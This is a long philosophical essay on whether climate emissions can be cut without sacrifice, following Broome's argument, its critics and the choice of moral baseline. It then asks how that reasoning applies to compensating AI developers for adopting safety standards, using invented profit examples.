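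Suppose generation A's emissions harm generation C, which it never meets, and generation B overlaps with both. When B is young, it gives 3 units to A. When B is old, it receives 4 from C, which is just enough to make up for the wait. If A gives up 2 units to cut emissions, and this spares C 10 units of harm, A ends up 1 ahead, B is level and C is 6 ahead. A pension scheme can pass payment back in this way, since the young pay for the pensions of the old and later receive pensions from people younger still. A longer chain of generations can pass payment back over centuries. The authors accept that the possible improvement is limited by how much payment can be passed back.

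### The World Climate Bank

A world government that controlled investment could build wind farms instead of roads. In a capitalist economy, private investors decide what to build, so Broome and Foley propose making this switch with a carbon price and public debt. Governments would sell bonds to investors and use the money to cut emissions and to compensate people for the carbon price. Investors who buy bonds have less to put into ordinary capital, and the borrowing raises interest rates, so investors drop the least profitable private projects.

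Government borrowing moves consumption from the future to the present, even though lender and borrower are always alive at the same time. Borrowing today takes money that would have been invested and gives it to consumers. When the debt falls due, a future government takes money from the consumers of its own time through taxes and pays it to the original lenders' heirs, whom Broome expects to reinvest most of it.

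The revenue from a carbon tax can cover part of the compensation, and governments can return it by cutting other taxes. Those taxes also create inefficiency, so cutting them provides a little extra benefit. But the revenue would cover all the compensation only in a country whose tax system was already extremely inefficient, so the rest has to come from debt.

Few governments could borrow for long enough. Broome and Foley point out that "long-term" in bond markets means about fifty years, while climate change unfolds over two to four centuries. Their World Climate Bank would issue bonds lasting perhaps 300 years. National governments would own it jointly, as they do the World Bank, and it would pay interest from carbon taxes or the sale of emission permits. This income would shrink as people burn less fuel, so the bank could also claim a share of governments' general revenue. They suggest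 making membership a condition of belonging to the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, to discourage members from leaving. Broome adds that the bank could lend to countries that have reached their own credit limits.

### What Broome does not claim

Broome ranks three responses to climate change. The worst is business as usual. The second best is "Compensation", a Pareto improvement in which the present generation cuts emissions and makes up its losses by leaving less to the future. The best is "Optimum", in which the present generation cuts emissions and bears at least some of the loss itself. In the example, the present generation could take the 5 units from its own consumption instead of from ordinary investment. It would lose 5, but later people would gain 15 instead of 7.

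The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagree about how much the present generation should give up, but the work of both implies that the best outcome involves some sacrifice. Stern recommends giving up perhaps 2% of income for a much larger rise in world income 150 years from now. Broome accepts that they are right about the best outcome, and says that Compensation "is not a good solution".

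A Pareto improvement also leaves injustice in place. In Broome's example, a noisy person prevents a neighbour from sleeping, and the neighbour pays for quiet. Both are better off, but the noise was unjust and the victim has had to pay to stop it. Broome and Foley deny that today's emitters have any right to compensation. They want most of the gains to go to poor people and to those who have emitted little, which would reduce the injustice. Broome thinks the injustice is mainly between people alive at the same time, since later generations inherit capital that may more than make up for the damage.

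Broome settles for less than the best for a practical reason. Governments set speed limits because too few drivers would slow down for moral reasons alone. When Broome wrote, international negotiators had been appealing to the morality of nations for some twenty-five years, and the response had been far too small. He therefore prefers to appeal to self-interest. Bernstein reports that Stern and Nordhaus favour a contrasting approach, which Broome calls "efficiency with sacrifice". Broome also hopes that Compensation could lead to Optimum if people later cancelled the debt.

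Every nation can benefit if all of them cut emissions, but each nation still does better by emitting freely while the others cut. Broome calls this the commons problem and sees international agreement as the only solution. Nations would also have to bargain over how to divide the gains, which he hopes will be easier than dividing a burden.

By 2024 Broome was arguing for fully compensating everyone whom a carbon tax would otherwise harm. Ordinary consumers can block such a tax, as in France, where mass protests in 2018 forced the government to stop raising a small one it had introduced in 2014. Broome regards the fossil-fuel industry as a far more powerful opponent, and cites an estimate that campaigners against climate science spent almost $1 billion a year between 2003 and 2010. He describes some owners of fossil-fuel reserves as bad people who have told deliberate lies and deserve punishment,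 but he would still buy them out. He calls this unjust but worth accepting, because emissions were still rising after thirty years of moral appeals.

### People who would not otherwise exist

The most philosophical objection to the argument is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Every person comes from a particular egg and sperm. A serious climate policy would change how people travel, whom they meet and when they conceive, so within a couple of generations the population would be made up of entirely different people. Broome imagines Sarah, who lives 150 years from now and has a poor life because the present generation let the climate change. She can't complain that it should have cut emissions for her sake, because if it had, she would never have existed. Broome concludes that the present generation does Sarah no injustice, though it still violates a duty to make the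 world better.

Kelleher turns this reasoning against the claim that nobody need make a sacrifice. He reconstructs Broome's argument as follows:

1. The problem of climate change consists in the Pareto inefficiency that greenhouse gas causes.
2. It is possible to remove any Pareto inefficiency without sacrifice.
3. So it is possible to solve the problem of climate change without sacrifice.

The second premise follows from the definition of inefficiency, so Kelleher disputes the first. Economists measure a harm by what its victims would pay to avoid it, and the argument depends on that measure. Kelleher gives the example of someone whose home-made vitamins add years to his own life, while the pollution from making them takes years off a neighbour's. Even if the neighbour loses more years than the vitamin-maker gains, she may not have the money to pay him to stop. In that case the harm is greater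 than the benefit, but no Pareto improvement is possible.

Even if Sarah had money, she would pay nothing for a policy that prevents her from ever existing, provided her life is worth living. The same is true of everyone else who would live in the distant future under business as usual. If we measure the harm to these people by what they would pay to avoid it, the harm might be close to zero, and there might be no inefficiency to remove. But climate change would still be just as serious a problem, so Kelleher concludes that the problem must be more than inefficiency.

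This part of the objection only partly applies to Broome, who himself says that climate change involves injustice and a bad distribution of wealth as well as inefficiency. He could drop the first premise and claim only that the inefficiency can be removed without sacrifice. Kelleher's further point threatens even this narrower claim. The people who would exist under a new climate policy would prefer that policy, while those who would exist under business as usual would prefer business as usual. If both groups count, either choice has losers, so neither state dominates the other.

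Kelleher thinks non-identity offers another way to avoid sacrifice. A couple who decide not to have a baby don't make anyone worse off. Similarly, if people cut emissions and compensate themselves by leaving less capital, they don't harm those who would have lived under business as usual but now never will. The people who live instead owe their existence to the policy, and on Kelleher's view they benefit from it, so nobody is worse off.

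This argument seems to permit too much. It would also allow the present generation to leave far less capital than Broome has in mind, as long as later lives were still worth living. Kelleher acknowledges that his argument leaves it unclear why climate change is a serious problem. He answers that people have a duty to make the future good as well as a duty not to harm anyone, and that cutting emissions with compensation serves the first duty better than business as usual does.

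### Broome's revised notion of efficiency

Broome said in his 2012 lecture that the economics needed some modification to deal with non-identity. He later conceded that the usual lessons fail for harms that reach across generations. An obvious repair is to consult only the people who would exist in both of the states being compared, but this can rank states in a circle, as the following three states show.

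| | Ann | Ben | Cath |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | fair life | good life | never exists |
| State 2 | never exists | fair life | good life |
| State 3 | good life | never exists | fair life |

Ben is the only person who exists in both states 1 and 2, and he prefers state 1. Cath is the only one in both 2 and 3, and she prefers state 2. Ann is the only one in both 3 and 1, and she prefers state 3. Each state is therefore better than one of the others and worse than the third, so the method is useless for choosing among them.

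Broome's solution is to treat present and future people differently. A change is a constrained Pareto improvement if at least one present person prefers it, none prefers the status quo, and future people, whoever they are, together get resources at least as good as future people would have had without it. The switch of 5 units can pass this test because it leaves present consumption at 80 and raises the later total from 12 to 19.

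The weakness in Broome's argument is that resources at least as good in total don't guarantee lives at least as good. If business as usual leads to 6 later people with 2 units each, the switch might happen to lead to 19 with only 1 each. Every later person could then be worse off than anyone would have been under business as usual, even though the switch counts as an improvement. Broome admits this and suggests that factual assumptions about population growth might rule out such cases, but he doesn't supply those assumptions.

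The revision also weakens some of the lessons. Broome can prove that people can get as close as they like to an efficient state, but not that they can reach one. The claim that a carbon price makes the economy efficient now depends on measuring resources by the expected preferences of the people who would live in the efficient state, and those expectations may be wrong. In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, a list of his work with summaries, Broome (2024) says that the new notion saves the lessons "at the cost of reducing their practical significance". The revision still supports the claim that nobody alive today need end up in a state she disprefers.

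### Lawlor's attack on the economics

Lawlor objects to settling such a question by theory alone. Foley's model has only four quantities: the three parts of present output and the consumption of future generations. None represents energy or raw materials. Lawlor argues that whether people can cut emissions without loss depends on facts about the world, and that engineers are better placed than economists to discover them.

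One such fact is that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as experiments by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found. Lawlor imagines someone who has just paid £350,000 for a house, the most she was willing to pay, when the government decides to knock it down for a railway. She would probably want more than £350,000 in compensation. Lawlor infers that compensation is itself inefficient.

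The theory can partly account for people's aversion to losses. The $4 Tyler wants for his first cigarette is already the sum he would demand to give it up. If he hated losses so much that he wanted $12, Brittany wouldn't pay it, and five cigarettes a day would be efficient. So such aversion reduces the number of deals that suit both sides. It may also undermine the idea that polluters would accept almost nothing for their last bit of pollution. As Lawlor says, how much room for improvement remains is then a question of fact.

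Compensation also has to give people something worth having, and extra income is of little use if everything they want to buy takes energy to produce and less energy is available. Lawlor cites the physicist David MacKay, who estimated in 2009 that renewable power could make a big contribution to Britain's energy only on an enormous scale, with wind farms covering an area the size of Wales and solar panels covering half that area. Such estimates go out of date, but Lawlor's point is that the argument needs one. In Lawlor's extreme case, people have to stop using fossil fuels immediately and have no other source of energy, so no amount of borrowing could make up for what they lost.

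That case doesn't refute the first two lessons, which require only that people can remove the inefficiency. If energy were that scarce, the improvement that left everyone at least as well off might be a very small cut in emissions, like persuading Tyler to give up a single cigarette. But the case does show that removing the inefficiency can fall far short of bringing climate change under control, which is what Broome's political hopes depend on.

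Broome's book *Climate Matters* (2012) suggests leaving fewer buildings, machines and irrigation systems to later generations. Lawlor also claims that this could do harm, because people mostly invest in such things for their own benefit. Analysts of large public projects regard twenty or thirty years as a relatively long horizon, and at a discount rate of 5%, a dollar of benefit in sixty years counts for about five cents today. If so, the cuts would harm the present generation; for example, neglected roads damage cars within a few years, and neglected bridges can kill people.

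To include this in the example, suppose that each unit of ordinary investment also brings present people 0.2 units of consumption in their lifetimes. They then lose 1 unit by moving 5. They could make up for this by cutting ordinary investment by another 1.25 units and consuming those instead. That cut would lose them 0.25 units of future benefits, leaving the 1 they need. Later people would lose another 2 units and still gain 5. If the initial gain were smaller, or the return on ordinary investment faster, later people might have no gain left.

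Cuts might also raise emissions. If one generation lets a building decay and the next has to replace it, the rebuilding may emit far more than the repairs would have. Lawlor supposes a hundred times as much, for illustration. Broome and Foley can partly answer this, because higher interest rates discourage the investments with the lowest returns, and timely repairs often have high ones. A carbon price would also make rebuilding more expensive. But neither stops an indebted government from cutting spending on its roads, and Lawlor's warning is strongest in that case.

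### Objections that reach the baseline

Better evidence about energy, roads or people's attitudes to loss could settle most of Lawlor's objections without changing Broome's definition of sacrifice. Lawlor's objection about borrowing, however, relies on a different baseline. A government can borrow only so much, and it could have spent the loan on schools or museums instead of wind farms. Lawlor compares the wind farm with the best use of the loan, and so counts doing without a museum as a sacrifice. Broome compares it with business as usual, so doing without the museum is a sacrifice only if the government would otherwise have built it. If the government would not have borrowed at all, its citizens have missed an opportunity but are no worse off than they would have been.

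Even if every economic assumption were true, the injustice Broome concedes would remain. An emitter who demands compensation for stopping starts from a position in which he harms others for free. Any argument that measures sacrifice against business as usual has the same problem, whatever the harm, because business as usual includes the wrongs people would have gone on committing.

Non-identity is a problem for other baselines too. Saying that someone has gained or lost means comparing two situations, and she has to exist in both. A fairer baseline than business as usual would not help with Sarah, because she might not exist under that one either. But the problem arises only for people whose existence depends on the choice. The owner of an oil field and the taxpayer who buys her out both already exist, so we can ask what either of them would lose.

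## What changes if the comparison is with adequate conditions?

Suppose a man has been dumping his household rubbish in his neighbour's garden. The council makes him stop, and he now pays £10 a week to have it collected. He is £10 a week worse off than under business as usual, but no worse off than a man who had always paid for collection. He never had any right to use the garden, and few people would say that he has made a sacrifice, let alone that his neighbour should reimburse him.

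According to a University of Reading report of one of his lectures, John Broome accepts that morality would never require you to compensate someone for not harming you. He would pay emitters anyway, for practical reasons. *Climate Justice Beyond Burden Sharing* describes a continuing debate among scholars about whether cutting emissions is a burden to be shared fairly or a way of avoiding harm to others. On the second view, emitters are in the position of the man with the rubbish, and it is less clear that they have a burden to share.

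### Must every emitter gain?

The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach hold that a climate treaty must leave every state better off by its own lights. Bernstein (2016), in *No Justice in Climate Policy?*, sets out their case and criticises it. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. States choose whether to join a treaty, and powerful states will not join one that makes them worse off.
2. Some demands of justice, such as compensation for past emissions, would make powerful states worse off.
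3. If those demands prevent a treaty, climate change will continue, and poor countries will suffer most.
4. So negotiators should seek the treaty with the largest net benefit to the world, and pay any state that would otherwise lose by joining.

Posner and Weisbach accept that some of these payments may go from poor states to rich ones. A rich state that expects little damage from climate change gains little from a treaty, while a low-lying island may lose everything without one. They also doubt that emitters owe anything for past damage. Because nobody can trace the causes precisely, they think compensation would make many people who did nothing wrong pay many who were never victims.

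The plan needs a surplus that the states can share. Budolfson (2021), in *Political Realism, Feasibility Wedges, and Opportunities for Collective Action on Climate Change*, points out that in mainstream economic models this surplus comes too late. Until nearly 2100, every region in a model by William Nordhaus has lower output under the best policy with a single worldwide carbon tax than under no policy. Poor countries would have to pay rich ones out of incomes that the tax had already reduced. People alive now can all gain only if they draw on the gains of later generations, as Broome proposes. But then almost every rich country could compensate its present citizens from its own future gains, without money from poor countries. Budolfson mentions Russia and Canada as possible exceptions.

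Even with a surplus, paying states to join invites hard bargaining. If everyone knows that a treaty will fail without a certain large country, that country can refuse a payment that would leave it better off and hold out for more.

Budolfson's main objection also applies to Broome. Budolfson describes a "realist argument", which starts from the premise that nations act only in the interests of their current citizens. Large cuts in emissions would leave the citizens of many rich nations worse off than under business as usual unless somebody compensated them, so the realist concludes that compensating them is the best feasible policy. Budolfson replies that this doesn't follow, because a nation's interests depend on what other nations do. Suppose cutting emissions costs a nation 10, but its trading partners will impose tariffs that cost it 15 if it refuses. A purely selfish nation would make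 the cuts, even though it would be 10 worse off than under business as usual and would receive no compensation.

Threats against a large country by its partners may not be believable, because it might retaliate. Budolfson therefore suggests a treaty whose first limit on emissions would be so loose that no member would have to make costly cuts. The limit would then tighten every year, however many countries had joined, and members could tax imports from countries that didn't comply. He thinks such a treaty, combined with other measures, may work better than paying large emitters, though he doesn't claim it is sure to work.

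### Bribe, theft or extortion

Broome says that, under his own plan, those who suffer from emissions "in effect bribe emitters not to harm them". The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thinks even this description is too generous, because future people cannot offer a bribe. People alive now would instead be borrowing in their name. Gardiner calls this theft if future people would not endorse the deal, and extortion if they would endorse it only because present people wrongly threaten them.

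Whether a demand for payment is extortion depends on the baseline. The most influential modern account is Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises. On a simplified version of Nozick's conditions, one person coerces another by announcing that they will bring about a bad consequence if the other makes a certain choice. The other person must believe the announcement and avoid that choice at least partly because of it.

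A robber who says "your money or your life" meets these conditions. A shopkeeper who offers £50 for a watch does not, although he too gives the owner a reason to part with something. The robber leaves his victim worse off than if they had never met, while the shopkeeper's offer doesn't make the owner worse off. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that accounts of this type focus on how a demand changes the recipient's situation. They therefore need a baseline to measure the change from.

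Nozick's hardest cases are those in which the normal course of events is itself wrong. In one example, an owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the slave should not be beaten at all. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

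The same test can also select the normal arrangement as the baseline. A dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict for money says that today he will supply them only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality may require the dealer to supply no drugs at all, but the addict prefers the normal arrangement, and compared with that arrangement, the dealer is making a threat. The philosopher Daniel Lyons objected to letting the recipient's preference determine the baseline.

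Nozick's test supports part of Gardiner's charge. A rich state that demands money from a poor island in return for cutting its own emissions is making an offer compared with business as usual, but a threat compared with a world in which nobody wrongfully damages the island's climate. The islanders would prefer that world, so the test counts the demand as a threat. But on Nozick's conditions nobody can coerce future people, because nobody can announce anything to them. If present people wrong them by borrowing in their name, "theft" describes the wrong better than "coercion".

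Bernstein replies that neither word is justified until we know how much each generation should save for the next. Taking something is theft only if somebody had a right to it. She adds that the debt in Broome's plan would not burden later generations as a whole, because they would owe it to one another. But they would still inherit less, and whether that wrongs them depends on what they should have inherited.

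Budolfson doubts that Broome's plan is unjust at all. A carbon tax slows the whole economy, which hurts poor people now, particularly in developing countries, while mainstream models predict that people in the future will be much richer. Making the richest of them pay could be fairer than making today's poor pay. His worry is practical: governments might raise the money by cutting schools and pensions for the future poor. His argument also shows the limits of my opening comparison, because a family that burns fuel to cook dinner is not much like a man who dumps rubbish next door.

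Budolfson treats Broome, Posner and Weisbach as supporters of the same argument. Broome's plan and Posner and Weisbach's plan would both pay emitters, but Bernstein thinks the differences between them matter. Broome calls the payments unjust and wants the victims of climate change to receive most of the gains, while Posner and Weisbach deny that emitters owe compensation. Broome's bank would pay everyone who loses from the emissions cuts, including the poor, whereas Posner and Weisbach would pay some states simply because they are strong enough to refuse.

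Bernstein thinks it matters whether the person signing a cheque regrets the injustice, because a treaty that strong states impose by hard bargaining will make the weak resentful and the strong contemptuous, and both will cheat. She also distinguishes two meanings of "a moral approach". One is trying to make governments act from moral motives, which she agrees is not enough. The other is choosing only morally permissible policies, which a negotiator can insist on while appealing only to self-interest.

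### Measuring from what is just

In these disputes, one side measures gains and losses against what would happen, and the other against what ought to happen. The second kind of baseline is called moralised. Philosophers have used moralised baselines well beyond climate change, and two examples illustrate their uses and assumptions.

Thomas Pogge's *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) argues that the governments of rich countries harm the world's poor through the rules they impose on trade, debt and finance. These rules foreseeably leave a great many people in severe poverty, and feasible alternatives would leave far fewer. Pogge counts this as harm because he compares the condition of the poor with what it would be under institutions that met a minimum standard of justice. He rejects the common view that rich countries merely fail to help, which compares the poor with their ancestors or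 with how they would live if there were no international trade.

On this view, the harm could continue even if poverty fell every year. If a landlord illegally overcharges his tenant by £200 a month and then reduces the overcharge to £150, the tenant is £50 a month better off than before but still £150 worse off than under a lawful rent. But Pogge's baseline makes it hard to distinguish harming people from failing to help them. If just institutions would include generous aid, anyone who upholds institutions without it counts as doing harm.

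In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that pre-tax income is not a neutral starting point for judging taxes. People often judge a tax by how much it takes from that income, as if the income were already theirs. But nobody could earn a modern salary without courts, contracts, property law and police. Those require a government, and a government requires taxes, so nobody could have had their pre-tax income in a world without taxes. Murphy and Nagel ask instead whether the whole system, taxes included, distributes income justly.

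The philosopher Peter Dietsch applies their argument to carbon taxes in Justice Everywhere's *The climate justice debate has a baseline problem*. Most carbon taxes charge everybody the same rate, which rich people hardly notice, though they cause far more emissions than others. Dietsch favours a steeply rising rate, which might start at $100 a tonne and reach $1,000 or $10,000 once a person's emissions pass 10 or 20 tonnes a year. He says the rich would have no legitimate complaint, because existing fortunes partly reflect injustice, so some of that wealth is legally but not morally theirs.

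We can know that some wealth is unjust without knowing whose, or how much of it. A surgeon who earned her money fairly and a man who inherited the proceeds of fraud might emit the same amount and pay the same tax. Dietsch's argument means we can't assume that both are entitled to all they have now, but we would need a full theory of justice to say what either is entitled to.

### Past emissions as an entitlement

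Grandfathering treats people's past conduct as the baseline for what they may do in future. In climate policy, it gives each country a share of permitted emissions in proportion to its past emissions. Bartmann, Halsband and Schapper (2023), in *Climate Justice*, trace it to political bargaining more than to any established theory of justice. It can look fair because every country cuts by the same percentage.

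Suppose two countries have equal populations, and one emits 80 units and the other 20. They agree to cut the total by a fifth. Under grandfathering, they may emit 64 and 16. If they instead give each person an equal share, each country may emit 40. Measured from its past emissions, the larger emitter gives up 16 units under grandfathering and 40 under equal shares. Measured from an equal share, it gives up nothing under grandfathering and receives 24 units of the other country's equal share.

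The philosopher Simon Caney sees a "perverse aspect" in grandfathering, which gives the most to those who did most to cause the problem. It also restricts the growth of countries that have emitted little. Luc Bovens defends grandfathering with John Locke's theory that people can acquire property by working on something that nobody owns, provided they leave enough for others. When companies built their factories, the atmosphere was free to use and seemed plentiful, and nobody knew about the damage. The companies planned on being able to continue. Bovens thinks this gives their past use some moral weight, though stronger considerations such as preventing direct harm can outweigh it. Carl Knight also thinks such expectations count for something, and would apply grandfathering mainly to divide emissions among rich countries.

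Peter Singer replies that Locke's proviso now counts against the large emitters, because they no longer leave enough for others. Caney himself suggests that grandfathering has a practical appeal, since it may persuade large emitters to join a scheme that later moves to fairer shares. Bartmann and colleagues conclude that the arguments mostly support a gradual change, to spare countries and companies hardship while they adapt, which is much less than a right to continue as before.

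Governments could apply grandfathering to AI too. A regulator might limit the total compute that developers use for risky training and divide it in proportion to what each used the year before. A developer that had held back for safety reasons would receive less than one that had not. Developers who expected the rule would also have a reason to use more compute before it took effect.

### The factories that earned money from waste

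The best-known example of this kind of incentive comes from the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Projects in developing countries earned credits for cutting emissions below a business-as-usual baseline, and buyers in rich countries could count the credits towards their own emissions targets.

Some of the largest projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The scheme counted a tonne of HFC-23 as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning one tonne earned 11,700 credits, or €117,000 at an illustrative price of €10 a credit. For every 100 tonnes of refrigerant it made, a factory that gave off 3 tonnes of HFC-23 could earn €351,000 by burning it, while a cleaner factory that gave off 2 tonnes could earn €234,000.

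In a 2007 article in *Nature*, the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that the credits from these projects would be worth up to €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would probably cost less than €100 million. Factories could make almost twice as much from the credits for destroying this waste gas as from selling the refrigerant.

Officials had foreseen the danger, so they gave credits only to existing factories and capped the amounts of refrigerant and waste gas that counted. The researcher Lambert Schneider studied the projects' records in 2011 and found that two factories produced less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits, and more once they could claim them again. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

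The scheme did pay for the destruction of a very powerful greenhouse gas, so it was not simply a waste of money. The case counts against paying people who cause harm when the payment grows with the baseline and the recipient can raise the baseline, but not against all such payments. A fixed sum based on old records would not have encouraged any factory to produce more waste, though it would still have rewarded those that produced the most in the past. Similarly, a government that paid AI developers for each dangerous training run they cancelled would give them a reason to plan more such runs.

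### Two meanings of adequate conditions

Comparing a developer's situation with adequate conditions avoids some of these problems, but "adequate conditions" can mean two things. It can mean that the risk to the public is acceptably low, whatever position that leaves the developer in. It can also mean that the developer has enough money, staff and compute to carry on its work.

Both ideas appear in the debate about who should pay for climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* considers whether polluters should pay for damage they could not have known about. One answer is that emitting has benefited them so much that, even after paying, they might be no worse off than if they had never emitted. For example, a company that gained 50 from its emissions and now pays 30 towards the damage is 30 worse off than if it paid nothing, but still 20 better off than if it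 had never emitted. Comparing the company with one that never emitted resembles a comparison with adequate safety.

A baseline of adequate conditions resembles Henry Shue's distinction between subsistence emissions, which people need to meet their vital needs, and luxury emissions. Many philosophers think it unfair to charge very poor people for their emissions if this would push them below a decent standard of living, even though those emissions do harm.

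This reasoning is harder to apply to a company. A person has a claim to food and shelter, but a company has no such claim to stay in business, and companies are routinely allowed to fail. A developer's survival may matter because of its staff and customers, or because its research is valuable, and anyone who uses adequate means as a standard should say which. They should also say what work the developer must be able to continue, since it might have enough resources to run its existing models but not to train a larger one.

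The developer in the earlier invented example expected a profit of 80 under business as usual and would make 60 if every firm met an adequate safety standard. Suppose it needs a profit of 40 to repay its lenders and fund its next model. If it adopts the full standard alone, customers leave for less careful rivals and its profit falls to 45.

Compare it with a start-up whose only product gives unreliable medical advice. In an adequately safe industry, the start-up could sell only enough to make 5, but it needs 20 to continue. A regulator makes it add some basic checks, which reduces its profit to 10.

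| | Profit with the measure | Profit if safety were adequate | Profit needed to carry on | Compared with adequate safety | Compared with adequate means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts the full standard alone | 45 | 60 | 40 | −15 | +5 |
| Start-up adds basic checks | 10 | 5 | 20 | +5 | −10 |

The developer can carry on, but is worse off than it would be if everyone were careful. The start-up is better off than it would be in a safe industry, but it will have to close. So the term "no-worse-than-adequate measure" needs two definitions. In the safety sense, the measure leaves a developer at least as well off as it would be if safety were adequate. In the means sense, it leaves a developer with at least enough to carry on its stated work.

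For the safety sense, we also have to specify which firms meet the standard. The figure of 60 assumes that they all do. If only this developer did, the baseline would be 45, and adopting the full standard alone would score zero. That score would leave out the 15 that the developer loses because its rivals don't meet the standard.

### Losses and complaints

One objection to the adequate-conditions baseline is that it leaves out real losses. When every firm adopts the full standard, the developer in the example scores zero, even though its investors have lost money and some of its engineers may have lost their jobs.

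Suffering a loss is different from having a complaint. Someone suffers a loss if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. She has a complaint if somebody has treated her wrongly or owes her something. The man who used to dump his rubbish is £10 a week worse off but has no complaint. The woman in Broome's example gains by paying a noisy neighbour for quiet, but she still has a complaint. A baseline that is good for measuring losses may therefore be bad for measuring complaints, and vice versa.

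Business as usual is the better baseline for measuring the developer's loss, and adequate safety is the better baseline for judging whether it has a complaint. When the developer adopts the full standard alone, it loses 35 compared with business as usual. It would have lost 20 of that even if every firm had been careful, and it has no complaint about the 20 if it owes the public that much care. It loses the other 15 because its rivals are less careful. It may well have a complaint about that, but against the rivals or a government that lets them carry on, not against the people its precautions protect.

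A developer might also object to how a change is made, even if it has no right to the profit it loses. If it built a product in good faith under the old rules and a regulator bans the product overnight, it can reasonably ask why it had no warning. Bovens and Knight's arguments are most persuasive here. They support giving the developer time to adjust, and perhaps some help, without implying that it may keep the product permanently.

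A duty to take a precaution also doesn't settle who should pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as separate questions for climate change. For instance, developing countries might have a duty to use clean technology while richer countries have a duty to pay for it. Similarly, a small developer might have to test its models while a public body pays part of the cost. The developer could then fairly object if the money never arrived, but not to having to run the tests.

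A harder objection is that people disagree about what is adequate, as they have for decades in climate policy. The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, while Nordhaus's "optimal" policy would allow 3.5°C by 2100. Even people who agree on the target may disagree about how sure they want to be of meeting it. By one estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, the world could emit another 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and have a 33% chance of staying within 1.5°C. For a 66% chance, the same science gives a budget half as large, 420 billion tonnes.

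The same could happen with AI. If a lenient safety standard would leave the developer with a profit of 50 and a strict one with 30, a measure that leaves it with 45 is a loss of 5 by the lenient standard and a gain of 15 by the strict one. Business as usual is uncertain too, but while better forecasts can reduce that uncertainty, they can't determine how much risk the public should have to accept.

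People also disagree about what kind of standard to use. *Coercive Wage Offers*, an article on whether employers can coerce workers by offering them jobs, notes that Nozick sets his moral baseline by people's existing rights. Some who otherwise share his approach would also consider what would do the most good. A developer might have a legal right to release a model even if withholding it would do more good, and the two approaches would then give different baselines.

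Theories of justice differ, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that very many of them would condemn threats to life, health, food and water. People who cannot agree on an ideal level of safety may still agree that some level is too low. A baseline set at that minimum would be less demanding, but fewer people could reject it.

The remaining objection is that the argument is circular. Suppose a critic says that a developer should adopt the full standard without compensation, because doing so costs it nothing compared with adequate conditions. The developer asks why those conditions are the right comparison. If the critic answers that they are the conditions in which developers do what they should, which includes adopting the full standard, she has assumed what she set out to prove. Bernstein makes a similar point in reply to Gardiner, that calling a thing stolen cannot show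 that someone has a duty to return it.

The critic can avoid circular reasoning by defending the standard on other grounds. She might argue that nobody may expose strangers to more than a certain risk of death without their consent, and then work out what precautions would keep a developer below it. The developer could reject her principle or dispute her calculation, but it could no longer accuse her of choosing a definition that excludes its loss. Both could also agree that the standard would reduce the developer's profit from 80 to 60, because that figure doesn't depend on who is right about the duty. They would disagree about whether the developer had any claim to the lost 20.

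## Does the climate argument carry over to AI developers?

Broome argues that people can eliminate the inefficiency caused by greenhouse gas emissions without anyone making a sacrifice. He doesn't apply the argument to AI. For it to apply, AI developers must impose some harm on outsiders, and the people at risk must be willing to pay more to reduce that harm than developers would need to accept. They must also have a way to pay, and nothing else can prevent the deal.

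### Harm to outsiders

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes some harms that have already happened. Criminals use AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent, although systematic data on how often this happens is scarce. Other harms are less certain but could be severe. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

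A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam may never have dealt with the AI's developer, and the developer pays her nothing. The scammer is mainly to blame, but Broome's argument applies whenever harm goes uncompensated, whoever is at fault. Developers bear some of the harm themselves, through lawsuits and lost customers. Little forces them to bear the rest, because most risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues report. A few jurisdictions, however, are turning some practices into law.

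In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones calls the externalities of AI labs huge and says the outcome without intervention is "almost certainly Pareto inefficient". He says this in his conclusion but does not derive it from his model, which contains one representative person and no developers.

AI also has external benefits. If a hospital uses a model to discover a drug, patients may gain far more than the developer can charge. A developer that can't collect the full value of such discoveries may do too little useful work as well as too little safety work. So externalities imply that some improvement is possible, but not that slower development would achieve it.

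### The price of measure D

In the invented example, the developer makes 80 under business as usual and 60 under measure D, in which every firm meets the full safety standard. Suppose its systems cause outsiders an expected harm of 50 under business as usual and 5 under measure D, measured by what outsiders would pay to avoid it. Measure D then costs the developer 20 and saves outsiders 45. If outsiders pay the developer anything from 20 to 45, neither side is worse off than under business as usual.

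| Payment | Developer's profit | Developer, compared with business as usual | Developer, compared with adequate conditions | Outsiders, compared with business as usual | Outsiders, compared with adequate conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −20 | 0 | +45 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | +20 | +25 | −20 |
| 30 | 90 | +10 | +30 | +15 | −30 |
| 45 | 105 | +25 | +45 | 0 | −45 |

If a developer is paid 30 for a safety measure that costs it 20, then 20 is compensation and 10 is profit when the baseline is business as usual. When the baseline is adequate conditions, the whole 30 is a reward, because the developer would have met the standard anyway and outsiders would have had the same safety without paying. People who object to paying someone to stop causing harm are using the second baseline.

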